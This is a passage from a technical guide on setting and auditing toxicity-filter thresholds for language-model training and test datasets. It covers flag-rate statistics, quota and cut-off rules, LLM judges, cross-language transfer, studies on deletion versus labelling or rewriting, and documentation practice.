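Text *by* a group needs a different method, since people don't usually name their own group when they write about other subjects. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to find out who had made the sites. They could assign a country to 63% of the sites, compared with 10% from web addresses alone. They left out race and gender, which people seldom state on such pages and which software could easily get wrong.

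#### Flag rates and intervals

The flag rate is the number of flagged texts that mention the group, divided by all texts that mention it. Because flag rates are usually small, the Wilson interval is a good choice, as it stays accurate near zero. For a flag rate *p* among *n* texts, it runs between

[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

with *z* = 1.96 for 95%. Here is an invented example with 1,500 questions about each of two religious groups.

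| | Questions | Deleted | Flag rate | 95% interval | Harmless among the deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muslims | 1,500 | 30 | 2.0% | 1.4–2.8% | 24 |
| Christians | 1,500 | 12 | 0.8% | 0.5–1.4% | 6 |

The filter deletes questions about Muslims 2.5 times as often as questions about Christians, the reference group. The 95% interval for that ratio is 1.3 to 4.9, calculated by dividing and multiplying the ratio by *e* raised to 1.96√(1/30 − 1/1,500 + 1/12 − 1/1,500). The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

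A good reference group is as similar as possible to the group of interest apart from the group identity itself. Comparing Muslims with "everybody else" would mean comparing questions about religion and conflict with questions about football. If many texts come from the same document, the formula gives an interval that is too narrow. The builder can instead draw whole documents at random, with replacement, recalculate the rate, and repeat this a thousand times. The interval is then the range of the middle 95% of those rates.

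A filter may delete too little from a small dataset for the builder to compare groups. StreamingQA's filter removed about 840 questions, so a group mentioned in 1% of all questions would lose about eight at the average rate. The interval for that group's removal rate would run from half the average rate to nearly twice it (0.3% to 1.1%). The builder can compare the groups' scores instead, because every question has a score even if few reach the threshold. Testing several thresholds also helps, as *Dolma* did for varieties of English.

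#### Reading what the filter removed

Someone has to read the deleted texts to find out whether a higher flag rate is unfair. In the example, annotators find that 24 of the 30 deleted questions about Muslims are harmless, as are 6 of the 12 about Christians. The filter removed six toxic questions about each group, so the whole difference comes from harmless questions, of which it removed four times as many about Muslims as about Christians.

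If 24 of the 30 had been real attacks on Muslims, the higher flag rate would not have been a concern. In a large corpus, annotators can read a random sample of the deletions for each group, without seeing which system flagged each text. Anyone who over-samples disputed cases should weight the results before reporting a percentage.

### Small losses of particular kinds of text

A filter with a low flag rate can still cause a serious loss if its deletions are concentrated in one kind of text. For example, a filter that deletes 500 of 100,000 texts mentioning gay people has a flag rate of only 0.5% for that group. But if 500 of the 100,000 texts give advice on sexual health and the filter deletes 300 of those, it has removed 60% of the advice. A model trained on the remaining data would still get 99,500 texts that mention gay people, but only 200 of them would give sexual health advice.

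Health information is at particular risk of being filtered out because it uses the same words for the body as pornography does. One sign of this is that C4's deleted pages included clusters on medicine and infant care. In the 2026 audit, FastText flagged a sentence about scraping rough skin from a wart to examine it. One annotator wanted to keep the sentence because removing it would deprive people with the condition of information.

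The annotators' written reasons are more useful than their 88.5% figure. They wanted to keep 76 of the 500 sentences as practical information, 54 as political viewpoints and 16 as first-person testimony. Like counterspeech, testimony is easy to lose because it often has to repeat the abuse it describes. Removing those 16 sentences would hardly change any group's flag rate, but a victim's account is difficult to replace with other text about the same group.

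The reasons also show how unsettled such judgments are. The students marked an advertisement for webcam performers for removal because it treated sex workers as commodities, but chose to keep a similar one for call girls in Hyderabad because some sex workers might feel unrepresented without it. A builder needs to decide beforehand which kinds of text the dataset should contain, or each annotator will decide individually.

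To find concentrated losses, a builder can sample both deleted and kept texts and have annotators record the kind of text as well as the group. If the corpus is too large to sample well by hand, the builder can cluster the deleted pages by vocabulary, as Dodge and colleagues did, to quickly see which subjects to look at.

Removal rates can differ far more between subjects than between groups of people. When Lucy and colleagues applied a common set of quality rules to the websites they studied, removal rates ranged only from 26% to 31% across regions of the world, but from 19% for legal sites to 47% for sites about women's fashion. Those rules aren't designed to detect toxicity, but a toxicity filter could also remove some subjects much more often than others, and an audit that compared only regions would miss this.

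## Other rules for placing a threshold

Few dataset builders choose a threshold by annotating score bands, as Liška and colleagues did. Most base it on how much text they are willing to lose, or on the rating scale that came with their classifier. These rules require much less reading, but they don't directly control how much of the deleted text is toxic.

### A fixed quota

*Apertus* removed the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages. This rule only requires ranking documents within each language. That was convenient because *Apertus* trained a separate classifier for each language, and a score of 0.7 in Polish may not mean the same as 0.7 in Spanish. The rule also determines in advance what share of documents is lost.

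The nine classifiers probably rank some harmless text very high. The Apertus team trained most of them on ratings from ToxicCommons, a dataset of old books and newspapers. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) explains that a language model rated each passage from 0 to 3 in five categories and was very sensitive to any description of violence. In the paper's training data, 36% of passages had a violence rating above 0, compared with 12% for religious bias, the next highest. The Apertus team counted any rating above 0 as toxic, so its top 5% may include a lot of war reporting. The team doesn't estimate how much of the deleted text was toxic.

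In this invented example, the same classifier scores two corpora of 100,000 texts each. The first contains 500 toxic texts (0.5%) and the second 10,000 (10%).

| Scores | Share of the toxic texts | Share of the harmless texts | Toxic share of the band, first corpus | Toxic share of the band, second corpus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9–1.0 | 40% | 0.2% | 50% | 96% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 20% | 0.8% | 11% | 74% |
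| 0.7–0.8 | 15% | 2% | 4% | 45% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 10% | 4% | 1% | 22% |
| Below 0.6 | 15% | 93% | 0.1% | 2% |

With a 30% bar, the threshold is 0.9 in the first corpus and 0.7 in the second (leaving out StreamingQA's extra clean band). A 5% quota deletes 5,000 texts from each corpus.

| Corpus and rule | Toxic texts deleted | Harmless texts deleted | Toxic texts left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% toxic, 5% quota | 395 | 4,605 | 105 |
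| 0.5% toxic, 30% bar | 200 | 199 | 300 |
| 10% toxic, 5% quota | 4,603 | 397 | 5,397 |
| 10% toxic, 30% bar | 7,500 | 2,700 | 2,500 |

In the first corpus, 92% of the texts the quota deletes are harmless. A 30% bar implies that keeping a toxic text is 2.33 times as bad as losing a harmless one. By that weighting, the quota's mistakes are as bad as losing 4,850 harmless texts, compared with 1,165 for no filter and 898 for the 30% bar. In the second corpus, the quota leaves more than half of the toxic texts in place.

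A better classifier would hardly help, because under the quota even a perfect one would delete 4,500 harmless texts from the first corpus and leave 5,000 toxic texts in the second.

Languages can differ this much within one dataset. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes the web collection that supplied most of Apertus's multilingual text. In 1,320 of its 1,868 language-script pairs, more than half of the documents come from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A 5% quota for these pairs would mostly delete scripture and encyclopedia articles. The Apertus team did not filter for toxicity outside the 20 languages with the most resources, which was probably wise.

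In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) ranked web documents by the probability a language model assigned to a hateful sentence coming next. Eleven colleagues then labelled samples from both sides of the removal threshold. Only 9.4% of the documents proposed for removal were harmful, and 83% were plainly harmless. Most of the rest reported on hatred or argued against it. Among the documents to be kept, 0.66% were harmful.

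The paper suggests that the proposed removals were the top 10% of the ranking. If so, about 1.5% of the corpus was harmful, and a 10% quota would have caught about 61% of that harmful text. Ngo and colleagues chose a stricter cut-off that removed 3.7% of the data, but they don't report how much of the removed data was harmful.

### Cut-offs on a rating scale

With a fixed score cut-off, the amount of text deleted depends on the corpus. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), which describes a Hindi language model, set apart every document with a toxicity rating of 4 or more, which was 498,892 of 83.6 million documents, or 0.6%. A 5% quota would have set apart more than eight times as many. About 0.8% of the Portuguese documents in *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) met the same cut-off. The thresholds in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* removed 0.6% of the passages they were applied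 to. These figures don't show that the cut-offs were right, but they suggest that 5% would be a lot for some corpora.

Builders who use word lists can set a cut-off on the proportion of listed words in a document. *From Data to Device* (2026), about a German-first model, uses a ratio of 0.005, or one profane word in 200, so that an isolated swear word doesn't get a document removed. A 2,000-word article could be kept with ten profane words, but a 100-word post with one would be removed. This rule is more lenient on long pages than the C4 blocklist, which deletes a page for a single match.

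#### Adding up categories

Arnett and colleagues add up the ratings in their five categories: race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, ability, and violence. The total ranges from 0 to 15.

| Class | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| No toxicity | Total of 0 to 3, with no category above 2 |
| Mild toxicity | Total of 4 to 6, or a 3 in one category and 0 in the rest |
| Toxic | Total of 7 or more |

The rule is deliberately lenient. Public-domain text is scarce, and much of it comes from the 18th and 19th centuries, so deleting everything offensive would remove a large part of the collection. Ordinary classifiers also do badly on scanned pages. In one test, a classifier reacted to capital letters and to words such as "army". A blocklist would remove old newspaper notices that use the word "bitch" for a female dog.

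A summed score can reach 7 only if a text scores in at least three categories. A pamphlet that openly promotes hatred of one race and calls for violence against it gets 3 + 3 = 6, which counts only as mild. An editorial with milder prejudices about race, gender and religion, and a hint of violence, gets 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 7, which counts as toxic. StreamingQA's filter avoids this problem by deleting a question that reaches the threshold in any one category. A dataset builder worried about attacks on minorities should probably look more closely at any text that scores 3 in a category other than violence.

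Arnett and colleagues don't delete the texts in the upper two classes, so misclassifying a text does less damage than it would in StreamingQA. But the scale is based on only around 15 human-annotated passages, so other dataset builders should read some texts near each boundary before adopting the scale.

### Two thresholds with a judge between them

A builder can also set two thresholds, keeping texts that score below the lower one, deleting those above the upper one, and checking the rest by another method. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built this into CuratorKIT, a software library for preparing the examples used to train a model after its main training. It scores each text with Detoxify in six categories and takes the highest score. By default, it keeps texts that score below 0.1 and rejects those above 0.5. It can use a language model to judge the texts in between.

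The upper threshold is the weak point, because the rule removes all text that scores above 0.5 without sending it to the judge, and it uses the same threshold for all six categories. StreamingQA needed thresholds from 0.55 to 0.90, though for a different classifier. Harmless texts that contain a swear word or an identity term may well score above 0.5, and the judge would be most useful for correcting these mistakes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues advise raising the lower threshold to 0.2 for clinical, legal and social science text, but that only reduces the number of calls to the judge and doesn't keep any of the harmless text that scores above 0.5.

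Band readings could set both thresholds. If losing a harmless text is 100 times as bad as having to get one verdict from the judge, the earlier calculation of when reading is worthwhile implies that a judge who answers correctly is worth using in bands that are about 0.4% to 99% toxic. An unreliable judge should be used in a narrower range of bands.

### Carrying thresholds between languages

In an early example of speakers setting thresholds for their own languages, Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues (2023, *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus*) asked native speakers of 13 languages to choose the cut-offs for web text with a visualisation tool. One cut-off, on the proportion of flagged words, removed about 1% of documents in each language.

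The instructions for the word lists are worth copying. Contributors kept only words that are always sexual and associated with pornography. They removed words with medical or everyday uses, all insults, and every word for a race or sexual orientation. As a result, a page could not be removed for containing the word "lesbian", but a page of racist abuse could stay. That tradeoff seems sensible for Laurençon and colleagues, who wanted to filter out pornographic spam.

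*CulturaX* (2023), which covers 167 languages, set its thresholds at percentiles of each language's data, whereas ROOTS relied on native speakers to choose them. The paper gives three reasons for the change: experienced native speakers are expensive, they look at only small samples, and some of the ROOTS cut-offs lay almost outside the range of the full data, so the filter did nothing.

Penedo and colleagues tested several ways of adapting English thresholds. These were for quality filters, such as limits on repetition, and not for toxicity.

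| Rule | Threshold in the new language |
| --- | --- |
| English | The English value, unchanged |
| MeanStd | As many standard deviations from the mean as in English |
| Quantile | The value that removes the same fraction as in English |
| 10Tail | The value that removes 10% of a reference text collection |
| MedianRatio | The English value, multiplied by the ratio of the two medians |

They trained 207 small models on differently filtered text in nine languages and compared their benchmark results. The best rule depended on the type of filter. 10Tail and Quantile, both calculated on Wikipedia, each did best for one group of quality filters, and MeanStd, calculated on web text, did best for the repetition filters. The finished pipeline's data outperformed earlier multilingual datasets in 11 of 14 languages, although data from some pipelines that experts had designed for a single language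 did better.

I would expect these rules to transfer badly to toxicity, 

because they carry over a position in the distribution and not a toxic share. Quantile is simply a quota borrowed from English. MeanStd can fail outright. Suppose English toxicity scores average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.10, so a threshold of 0.75 is seven standard deviations above the mean. In a language with an average of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the same distance gives 0.10 + 7 × 0.15 = 1.15, a score that no text can reach. Benchmark results wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem, since they measure neither abuse nor lost text about minorities.

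Reading a few documents can help correct a borrowed or guessed cut-off. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish model, first kept only documents that a quality classifier had labelled 3 or higher. It then examined the discarded documents labelled 2 and found that most were genuine news, recipes and articles. Some had matched the gambling word "bet" because it appears inside harmless words such as "Betondan" ("from concrete"). It lowered the cut-off to keep these documents.

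### Dolma and its successor

For its first version, *Dolma* ran two fast classifiers on each sentence of its web text, one for hate and one for sexual or otherwise unsuitable content. It compared two very different thresholds by training small models on the resulting datasets.

| Threshold | Content removed | Benchmark performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 5.5–7.3% | Generally lower |
| 0.0004 | 29.1–34.9% | Generally higher |

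They chose 0.4 anyway because the stricter threshold would have left them with too little text, and they planned to start from more web pages and filter harder next time. If they had chosen the threshold by benchmark performance instead, the filter would have deleted about a third of the content, and the benchmark scores would not have shown whose text was removed.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) doesn't list a toxicity score among the main steps for processing web pages in the successor, Dolma 3. The pipeline blocks known spam and adult websites, applies rules on length and repetition, and removes duplicates. It then sorts the pages into 24 topics, one of which is adult content, and 20 quality tiers within each topic. The builders decide how much to take from each of the 480 groups.

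Blocking websites catches pornography better than it catches a racist post on an ordinary forum. The quality tiers may affect the representation of minority groups more than the blocking does. Ettinger and colleagues give an example in which the lowest 40% of a topic is discarded and the top 5% appears seven times. The discarded share is eight times Apertus's quota, and a builder should check which groups' text falls within it.

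### Whether band readings scale

The number of texts to read depends on the number of bands and categories, and hardly at all on the size of the corpus. StreamingQA's rule required reading 1,800 of the 146,000 questions, and it would require reading about as many pages from a corpus of ten billion web pages if the thresholds fell in similar places. A large corpus is also more likely to have enough texts in every band for a full sample.

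Web pages take longer to read. Pages in Dolma 3 average about 840 tokens (word pieces), or roughly 630 words. At 250 words a minute, one annotator would need 76 hours to read 1,800 pages. If two annotators each read every page, their combined time would be about four working weeks. Ettinger and colleagues estimate the computing cost of training their larger model at about $2.75 million, so a month of reading is affordable for a project of that size.

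A dataset's variety is a bigger obstacle than its size, because each additional language or type of source needs its own judgments. Nine languages would need 16,200 judgments, and the 1,811 languages in Apertus would need nearly 3.3 million. The bands may also need different widths. Most of Dolma's scores were close to 0 or 1, and about a quarter of the content lay between its two candidate thresholds. Bands 0.05 wide would have put much of that quarter in the bottom band, so bands with equal numbers of texts would work better.

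Language models remove most of the expense. Arnett and colleagues needed 205 minutes on one H100 processor to rate 100,000 passages with Llama 3.1, and 5 minutes with Celadon, a small classifier they trained to imitate it. The costs below assume that an hour of processor time costs $2, the price Ettinger and colleagues use, and that web pages take as long to rate as those passages.

| Task | Llama 3.1 | Celadon |
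| --- | --- | --- |
| Rate all 9.67 billion Dolma 3 web pages | about $660,000 | about $16,000 |
| Rate 1,800 texts in each of 1,811 languages | about $220 | about $5 |

Judging the band samples costs almost nothing, even if prices are off by a factor of ten. The remaining problem is the judge's bias. Arnett and colleagues found that Claude 3 Haiku tended to rate passages as more toxic than their human annotators did, and GPT-3.5 as less toxic. Those models are old, but the choice of judge can still change where the threshold falls.

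People can correct for this by checking a few hundred of the judge's verdicts. If the judge flags a fraction *m* of a band, catches a fraction *s* of the toxic texts and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the harmless ones, the true toxic share is

*q* = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Suppose the judge flags 35% of a band, above a 30% cutoff for removal. If it catches 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones, the true toxic share is (0.35 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or about 21%, and the band should stay. These error rates have to be measured on texts near the threshold, where the judge probably makes more mistakes. Measuring them also requires fluent speakers, so using a judge doesn't solve the problem for most of the 1,811 languages.

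### Choosing a rule

The conditions below are rough, and a builder can combine rules.

| Rule | Corpus size | Languages | Human reading | Cost of mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Band readings | Thousands of flagged texts or more | One to about ten | Weeks per language for web pages | Both kinds are serious |
| Fixed quota | Very large, with text to spare | Dozens | Hours per language, as a check | Losing harmless text matters little |
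| Summed ratings | Small or irreplaceable | Those the rating model knows well | Days, near each boundary | Losing text is serious, and flagged text isn't simply deleted |
| Two thresholds and a judge | Up to millions of texts | Those the judge knows well | Days, to check verdicts | Single texts matter |
| Statistical transfer | Very large | Hundreds | Samples from a few languages | Low, as with many quality filters |
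| Fluent speakers at the cut-off | Any | About a dozen | Hours per language | Gross errors matter, exact rates don't |

A builder with little money can still improve a quota by reading 50 texts from just above its cut-off. In the first invented corpus, about 1% of texts there would be toxic, so the sample would probably contain one toxic text or none, and the builder would know to delete less. In the second, about 37 of the 50 would be toxic, and the builder would know to delete more. Reading 50 web pages of average length takes about two hours, and the builder would need to do this for each language.

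## Removing, labelling or rewriting flagged text

The amount of harmless text a builder should be willing to lose depends on what deleting the toxic text achieves. If a model trained on the filtered data is barely less abusive, even a small loss of text about a minority may be too much. Instead of deleting a flagged text, a builder can label it, rewrite it, or publish it with its score.

### What deletion does to a trained model

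In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) filtered a version of C4 made without its blocklist at five Perspective API thresholds, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each filtered dataset. They measured how often the models continued prompts with toxic text. After fine-tuning the models, they also measured how well they recognised toxic text and answered questions on other subjects. The changes below are relative to the model trained on all of C4.

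| Filter | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold 0.95 | 98% | 0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Threshold 0.9 | 95% | −9% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Threshold 0.7 | 86% | −24% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 76% | −35% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Threshold 0.3 | 61% | −52% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| C4 blocklist | 79% | −26% | −1.8% | not reported |
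| Inverse filter (deletes the least toxic text) | 92% | +16% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

Stricter filters produced less toxic models, but deleting the highest-scoring 2% of the text made no measurable difference. Halving the toxic output required a threshold of 0.3, which deleted 39% of the text. Mendu and colleagues judged that at most about 4% of the pages in such collections were toxic, so roughly nine-tenths of the deleted text was probably harmless.

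The losses in the last two columns are small. Longpre and colleagues trained only one model per filter, so a difference of less than a point could be due to chance. But recognition also declined as they tightened the filter on a second corpus, the Pile. Question answering may have weakened only because the models had less text to learn from.

In both corpora, the blocklist deleted about one and a half times as much text as a threshold with a similar effect on toxic output. A quality filter can also make output more toxic. When the team kept the 73% of C4 that most resembled Wikipedia and books, toxic output rose by 11%, perhaps because books contain a lot of strong language.

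Perspective API both filtered the training text and scored the output, so the improvement may partly reflect models avoiding whatever that classifier scores as toxic, including the names of minorities. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* checked its results with human raters. It trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 filtered at much stricter thresholds (0.2, 0.1 and 0.05), the last of which kept only 22% of the documents. The raters agreed that filtering made the models less toxic. But after the strongest measures, most of the output that Perspective API still scored as highly toxic was harmless. The word "gay" appeared in 30% of the most strictly filtered model's passages that scored above 0.5.

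The same researchers also tried leaving the training data unchanged and filtering the model's output instead. The model generated up to four continuations, and a separate classifier selected the least toxic.

| Method | Chance of a toxic continuation in 25 attempts, after a toxic prompt |
| --- | --- |
| No filtering | 87% |
| Training on the cleanest 22% of C4 | 41% |
| Filtering the output | 31% |
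| Both | 8% |

Deleting training text helped, but a developer who controls the output could do more by filtering that instead. Doing both worked best.

### What a filtered model loses

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts a text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each token. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, the strictest filter raised the loss by 0.17 on the web pages least likely to be toxic and by 0.9 on the most toxic ones. Overall, the model trained on the filtered data predicted text about as well as an unfiltered one with a third of its parameters.

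Filtering raised the loss more for some groups than for others. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and male actors almost equally well (losses of 3.414 and 3.412), but filtering raised the loss more for the sentences about actresses. Among ethnic groups, the loss rose most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. It also rose more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in white-aligned English, widening a gap that was already large (5.53 against 4.77).

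These thresholds are far below StreamingQA's, and the researchers did not train a comparison model on randomly reduced data. The size of the effect therefore doesn't apply to a light filter, though its direction fits the evidence that classifiers over-flag text about minorities.

Loss can also hide a bias. Suppose an output filter lets a given text through with a probability of at least ε. The filtered system then gives that text at least ε times its former probability, so for a text of *n* tokens the loss per token rises by at most

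−ln(ε) / *n*.

A filter that blocked 99 of every 100 passages about women would have ε = 0.01. On a passage of 100 tokens, the loss would rise by at most 0.046, which is easy to overlook. A builder should therefore read what the model writes about each group as well as measure its loss.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a similar pattern without filtering the original training corpus. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, further on non-toxic text, as *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) had done, and also tested methods that changed how it generated text. One of the methods multiplied perplexity (*e* raised to the power of the loss) by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. All the methods relied on labelled comments in which identity terms and African-American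 English were correlated with the label "toxic", and Xu and colleagues blame those labels for the bias.

Both studies date from 2021 and used models that are very small by current standards. A 2026 survey by Dan and colleagues still lists the suppression of dialect and identity-related speech as an open problem. But they cite these same two papers on the risks of filtering, so the survey adds less new evidence than its date suggests.

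### Toxic text that makes a model easier to correct

Developers now usually train a model further before releasing it, partly to make it less abusive. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether deleting toxic text still helps when models get this further training, in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data.

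They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which finds directions in a model's internal activity that separate toxic from harmless text, and pushes the activity away from the toxic side while the model writes. Another was preference training, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Strong steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, which raises its loss, so the table pairs results with a similar loss. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100.

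| Treatment | Training data | Toxicity on ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | C4 only | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| None | 10% 4chan | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Medium steering | C4 only | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Weak steering | 10% 4chan | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | C4 only | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| Medium steering | 10% 4chan | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
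| Preference training | C4 only | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 10% 4chan | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained without it. After preference training, it was much less toxic on both RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen, whose toxic prompts target minority groups. With steering, it was clearly better on ToxiGen, but the two models were about equal on RealToxicityPrompts when their losses were similar. With ordinary instruction fine-tuning, the 4chan text improved results by only about two points.

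Li and colleagues attribute the result to entanglement, the overlap between the directions that represent different concepts in a model. These directions overlap because a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. If *v*ᵢ is the unit vector for concept *i*, the concept's entanglement is the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*. In a toy model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, a rare concept overlapped less with the others as the team added examples of it. If toxicity behaves the same way, suppressing it in a model trained on little abusive text will also disturb other concepts.

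The experiment casts doubt on whether deletion always helps, but it only weakly supports adding abuse to a corpus. Steering worked less well when the share of abuse rose above 10%, which is already two to five times the share Mendu and colleagues found on the web. Li and colleagues also cite research in which later training bypassed a model's toxic abilities without removing them, so others could restore them. This is a greater concern for a developer who publishes a model's weights than for one who only sells access to the model.

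Builders of web collections can also delete more selectively. Mendu and colleagues would keep pages that discuss a harm without promoting it. Such pages made up 3.4% to 10.6% of each of their three collections. On a separate test of 1,680 short texts, GPT-4o with their prompt caught 91% of the toxic ones with a precision of 0.72, while Perspective API caught 55% with a precision of 0.82. Nobody has yet reported how a model behaves after training on pages filtered this way.

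### Keeping the text with a label

A builder can keep toxic text in a training set and label it, so that a model learns what abuse looks like and users can ask for non-toxic text. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) tested two kinds of label, one giving the toxicity score as a number and the other a sentence describing the post as toxic or non-toxic. Texts above a high threshold can get the toxic label and texts below a low threshold the non-toxic one, while those in between get none. Only some eligible texts receive a label, so that the model also learns to handle unlabelled text.

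Li and colleagues included both methods in their comparison. On ToxiGen, the numerical label reduced toxicity from 41.4 to 22.0 and the sentence reduced it to 19.0. On RealToxicityPrompts, toxicity fell only slightly, from 31.2 to 28.3 with the numerical label and 30.1 with the sentence. Labels may need more toxic examples than C4 contains.

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) labels individual sentences or lines by putting a "good" or "bad" marker in front of them. This still requires a threshold, but a stricter one means that fewer sentences are marked "good", whereas with a filter it would mean that more are deleted. The researchers suspect that a model trained only on marked text does worse on text without markers.

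Text can also be labelled by its source instead of by a toxicity classifier. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) gave models the source of each text during training. Their output was less toxic when they were then asked for text from English Wikipedia than when no source was named. The same request also reduced toxicity in a model trained without source labels, but by less. Source labels avoid a classifier's errors about identity terms, but they can't distinguish between a racist post and a support group on the same forum. Some of the improvement may come from subject matter, since encyclopedia topics seldom call for rude language.

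The main advantage of labelling over deletion is that it keeps harmless text in the corpus even when the classifier wrongly flags it. But if a classifier marks ordinary text about gay people as toxic, a model asked for non-toxic text may learn to avoid the subject. Anyone who can ask the model for non-toxic text can also ask it for toxic text. Labelling also offers no protection if the next user of the dataset removes the labels.

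### Rewriting the text or adding context

Rewriting is meant to remove the abuse from a text while keeping its meaning. Dan and colleagues list several collections of toxic sentences paired with neutral versions, including one with more than 10,000 English pairs and another with about 1,000 pairs in each of nine languages. Researchers usually evaluate a rewriting model by the share of its rewrites that a classifier labels non-toxic, how closely they match the originals in meaning, and how fluent they are. Some multiply the three results, so a model with 95%, 80% and 90% would score 0.68.

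A rewrite can do well on these measures even if it removes a minority group's name or way of speaking. A version of a harmless sentence without the word "gay" will probably get a lower toxicity score, read fluently and score as similar to the original on an automatic measure. Rewriting African-American English as standard English could do equally well. A builder who rewrites text should therefore count identity terms before and after, and have people who know the dialect read a sample.

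Politer wording also doesn't correct a false claim. The earlier question about burglaries, whose answer was "immigrants", would be better as "Whom did the columnist blame for most of the burglaries?" The answer would then describe what the columnist wrote. The new question still repeats the accusation, so a builder may prefer to delete the question altogether.

A rewritten question would have to pass the same checks as the original questions. For StreamingQA, Liška and colleagues kept a question only if three annotators agreed that it was factual, unambiguous and grammatical, and other annotators then had to answer it from the article. Rewriting and rechecking are feasible for the harmful questions among the 840 that their filter removed. Quotations are harder to rewrite, since changing the words of a quoted threat misreports what somebody said.

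If a corpus is too large to rewrite, its builder can add comments to flagged documents, as Minder and colleagues did, but anyone who downloads the corpus still gets the abusive text.

### Publishing the scores

Builders can also leave part of the decision to users. With the scores that Liška and colleagues released, a school could lower the profanity threshold from 0.65 to 0.5 to remove more questions. Nobody can raise the threshold, though, without the deleted questions.

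Releasing all the text with its scores would let users choose a looser threshold too. But it would also let anyone sort the file by identity attack score to find the worst attacks on minorities, and a news dataset may name the people attacked. Most users will probably load the default file and never look at the scores, so whoever publishes unfiltered text can't leave the responsibility for filtering it to them.

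A reasonable compromise is to publish the filtered dataset by default, release the deleted texts' record numbers and scores, and share the texts with researchers who agree not to pass them on. Record numbers are enough to find deleted texts that are public elsewhere, but not StreamingQA's questions, which exist only in the dataset.

Scores should come with the percentage of text in each band that is toxic, so that a user who lowers a threshold because it seems safer can see roughly how much harmless text this would remove.

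### Test sets, fine-tuning sets and pretraining corpora

The same mistake does different damage depending on what the dataset is for.

| Use | Deleting a harmless text about a group | Keeping a toxic text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test set | The test may no longer check what a model knows about the group | A hateful or false answer can count as correct |
| Fine-tuning set | The model gets less practice with the group | A few examples can change how the model behaves |
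| Pretraining corpus | One text hardly matters, but a bias repeated over millions does | One text hardly matters, and later training can suppress some of the effect |

Models should not be trained on a test set, so the experiments on training don't apply here. The bigger concern is how few questions mention some groups. A group that appears in 0.5% of StreamingQA's 8,758 human-written questions has about 44 of them, so ten false alarms would remove nearly a quarter. The case for reading every flagged question that mentions a group is therefore strongest for test sets.

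Most of StreamingQA is for fine-tuning, where toxic examples are more dangerous. Dan and colleagues describe research in which fine-tuning on a small toxic dataset in one language also made a model less safe in other languages. A lower threshold, such as 10%, makes sense here, particularly since a builder can often write harmless examples to replace the ones removed.

The case for deleting flagged text from a pretraining corpus is weaker than the practice's popularity suggests. In Longpre and colleagues' experiment, the light filter had no measurable effect, and the heavy ones deleted mostly harmless text. A developer who plans to train the model further and filter its output can set a higher threshold for deletion, or label flagged text instead of deleting it. A developer who will release the model without further training has more reason to delete.

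StreamingQA shows why a builder should consider these uses separately. Liška and colleagues describe a toxicity filter for the questions but none for the articles, and they trained their language models on more than ten million of those articles. Deleting questions kept them out of the fine-tuning and test sets, but the models were presumably still trained on many of the articles behind them.

### What to publish

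A dataset's documentation should give outsiders enough detail to repeat the filtering and, if they disagree with a decision, work out what would change under a different one. The last column shows how much of this detail Liška and colleagues provided.

| What to publish | Why others need it | StreamingQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier and exact version, with any prompt or policy | A threshold applies to only one version | Classifier named, no version |
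| Dates of scoring | Hosted classifiers change without notice | Not given |
| Definitions the annotators used | They decide what counts as toxic | Given in full |
| Texts, sample size and number judged toxic in each band | Others can apply a different bar | Only the sample size |
| Thresholds, bar and stopping rule | Others can filter new text the same way | All given |
| Number of annotators, their backgrounds, agreement and how disagreements were settled | A different pool might choose another threshold | Two per question, from a small group |
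| Residual toxicity, with sample size and interval | It shows what the filter missed | 0.5% of 1,000 questions, no interval |
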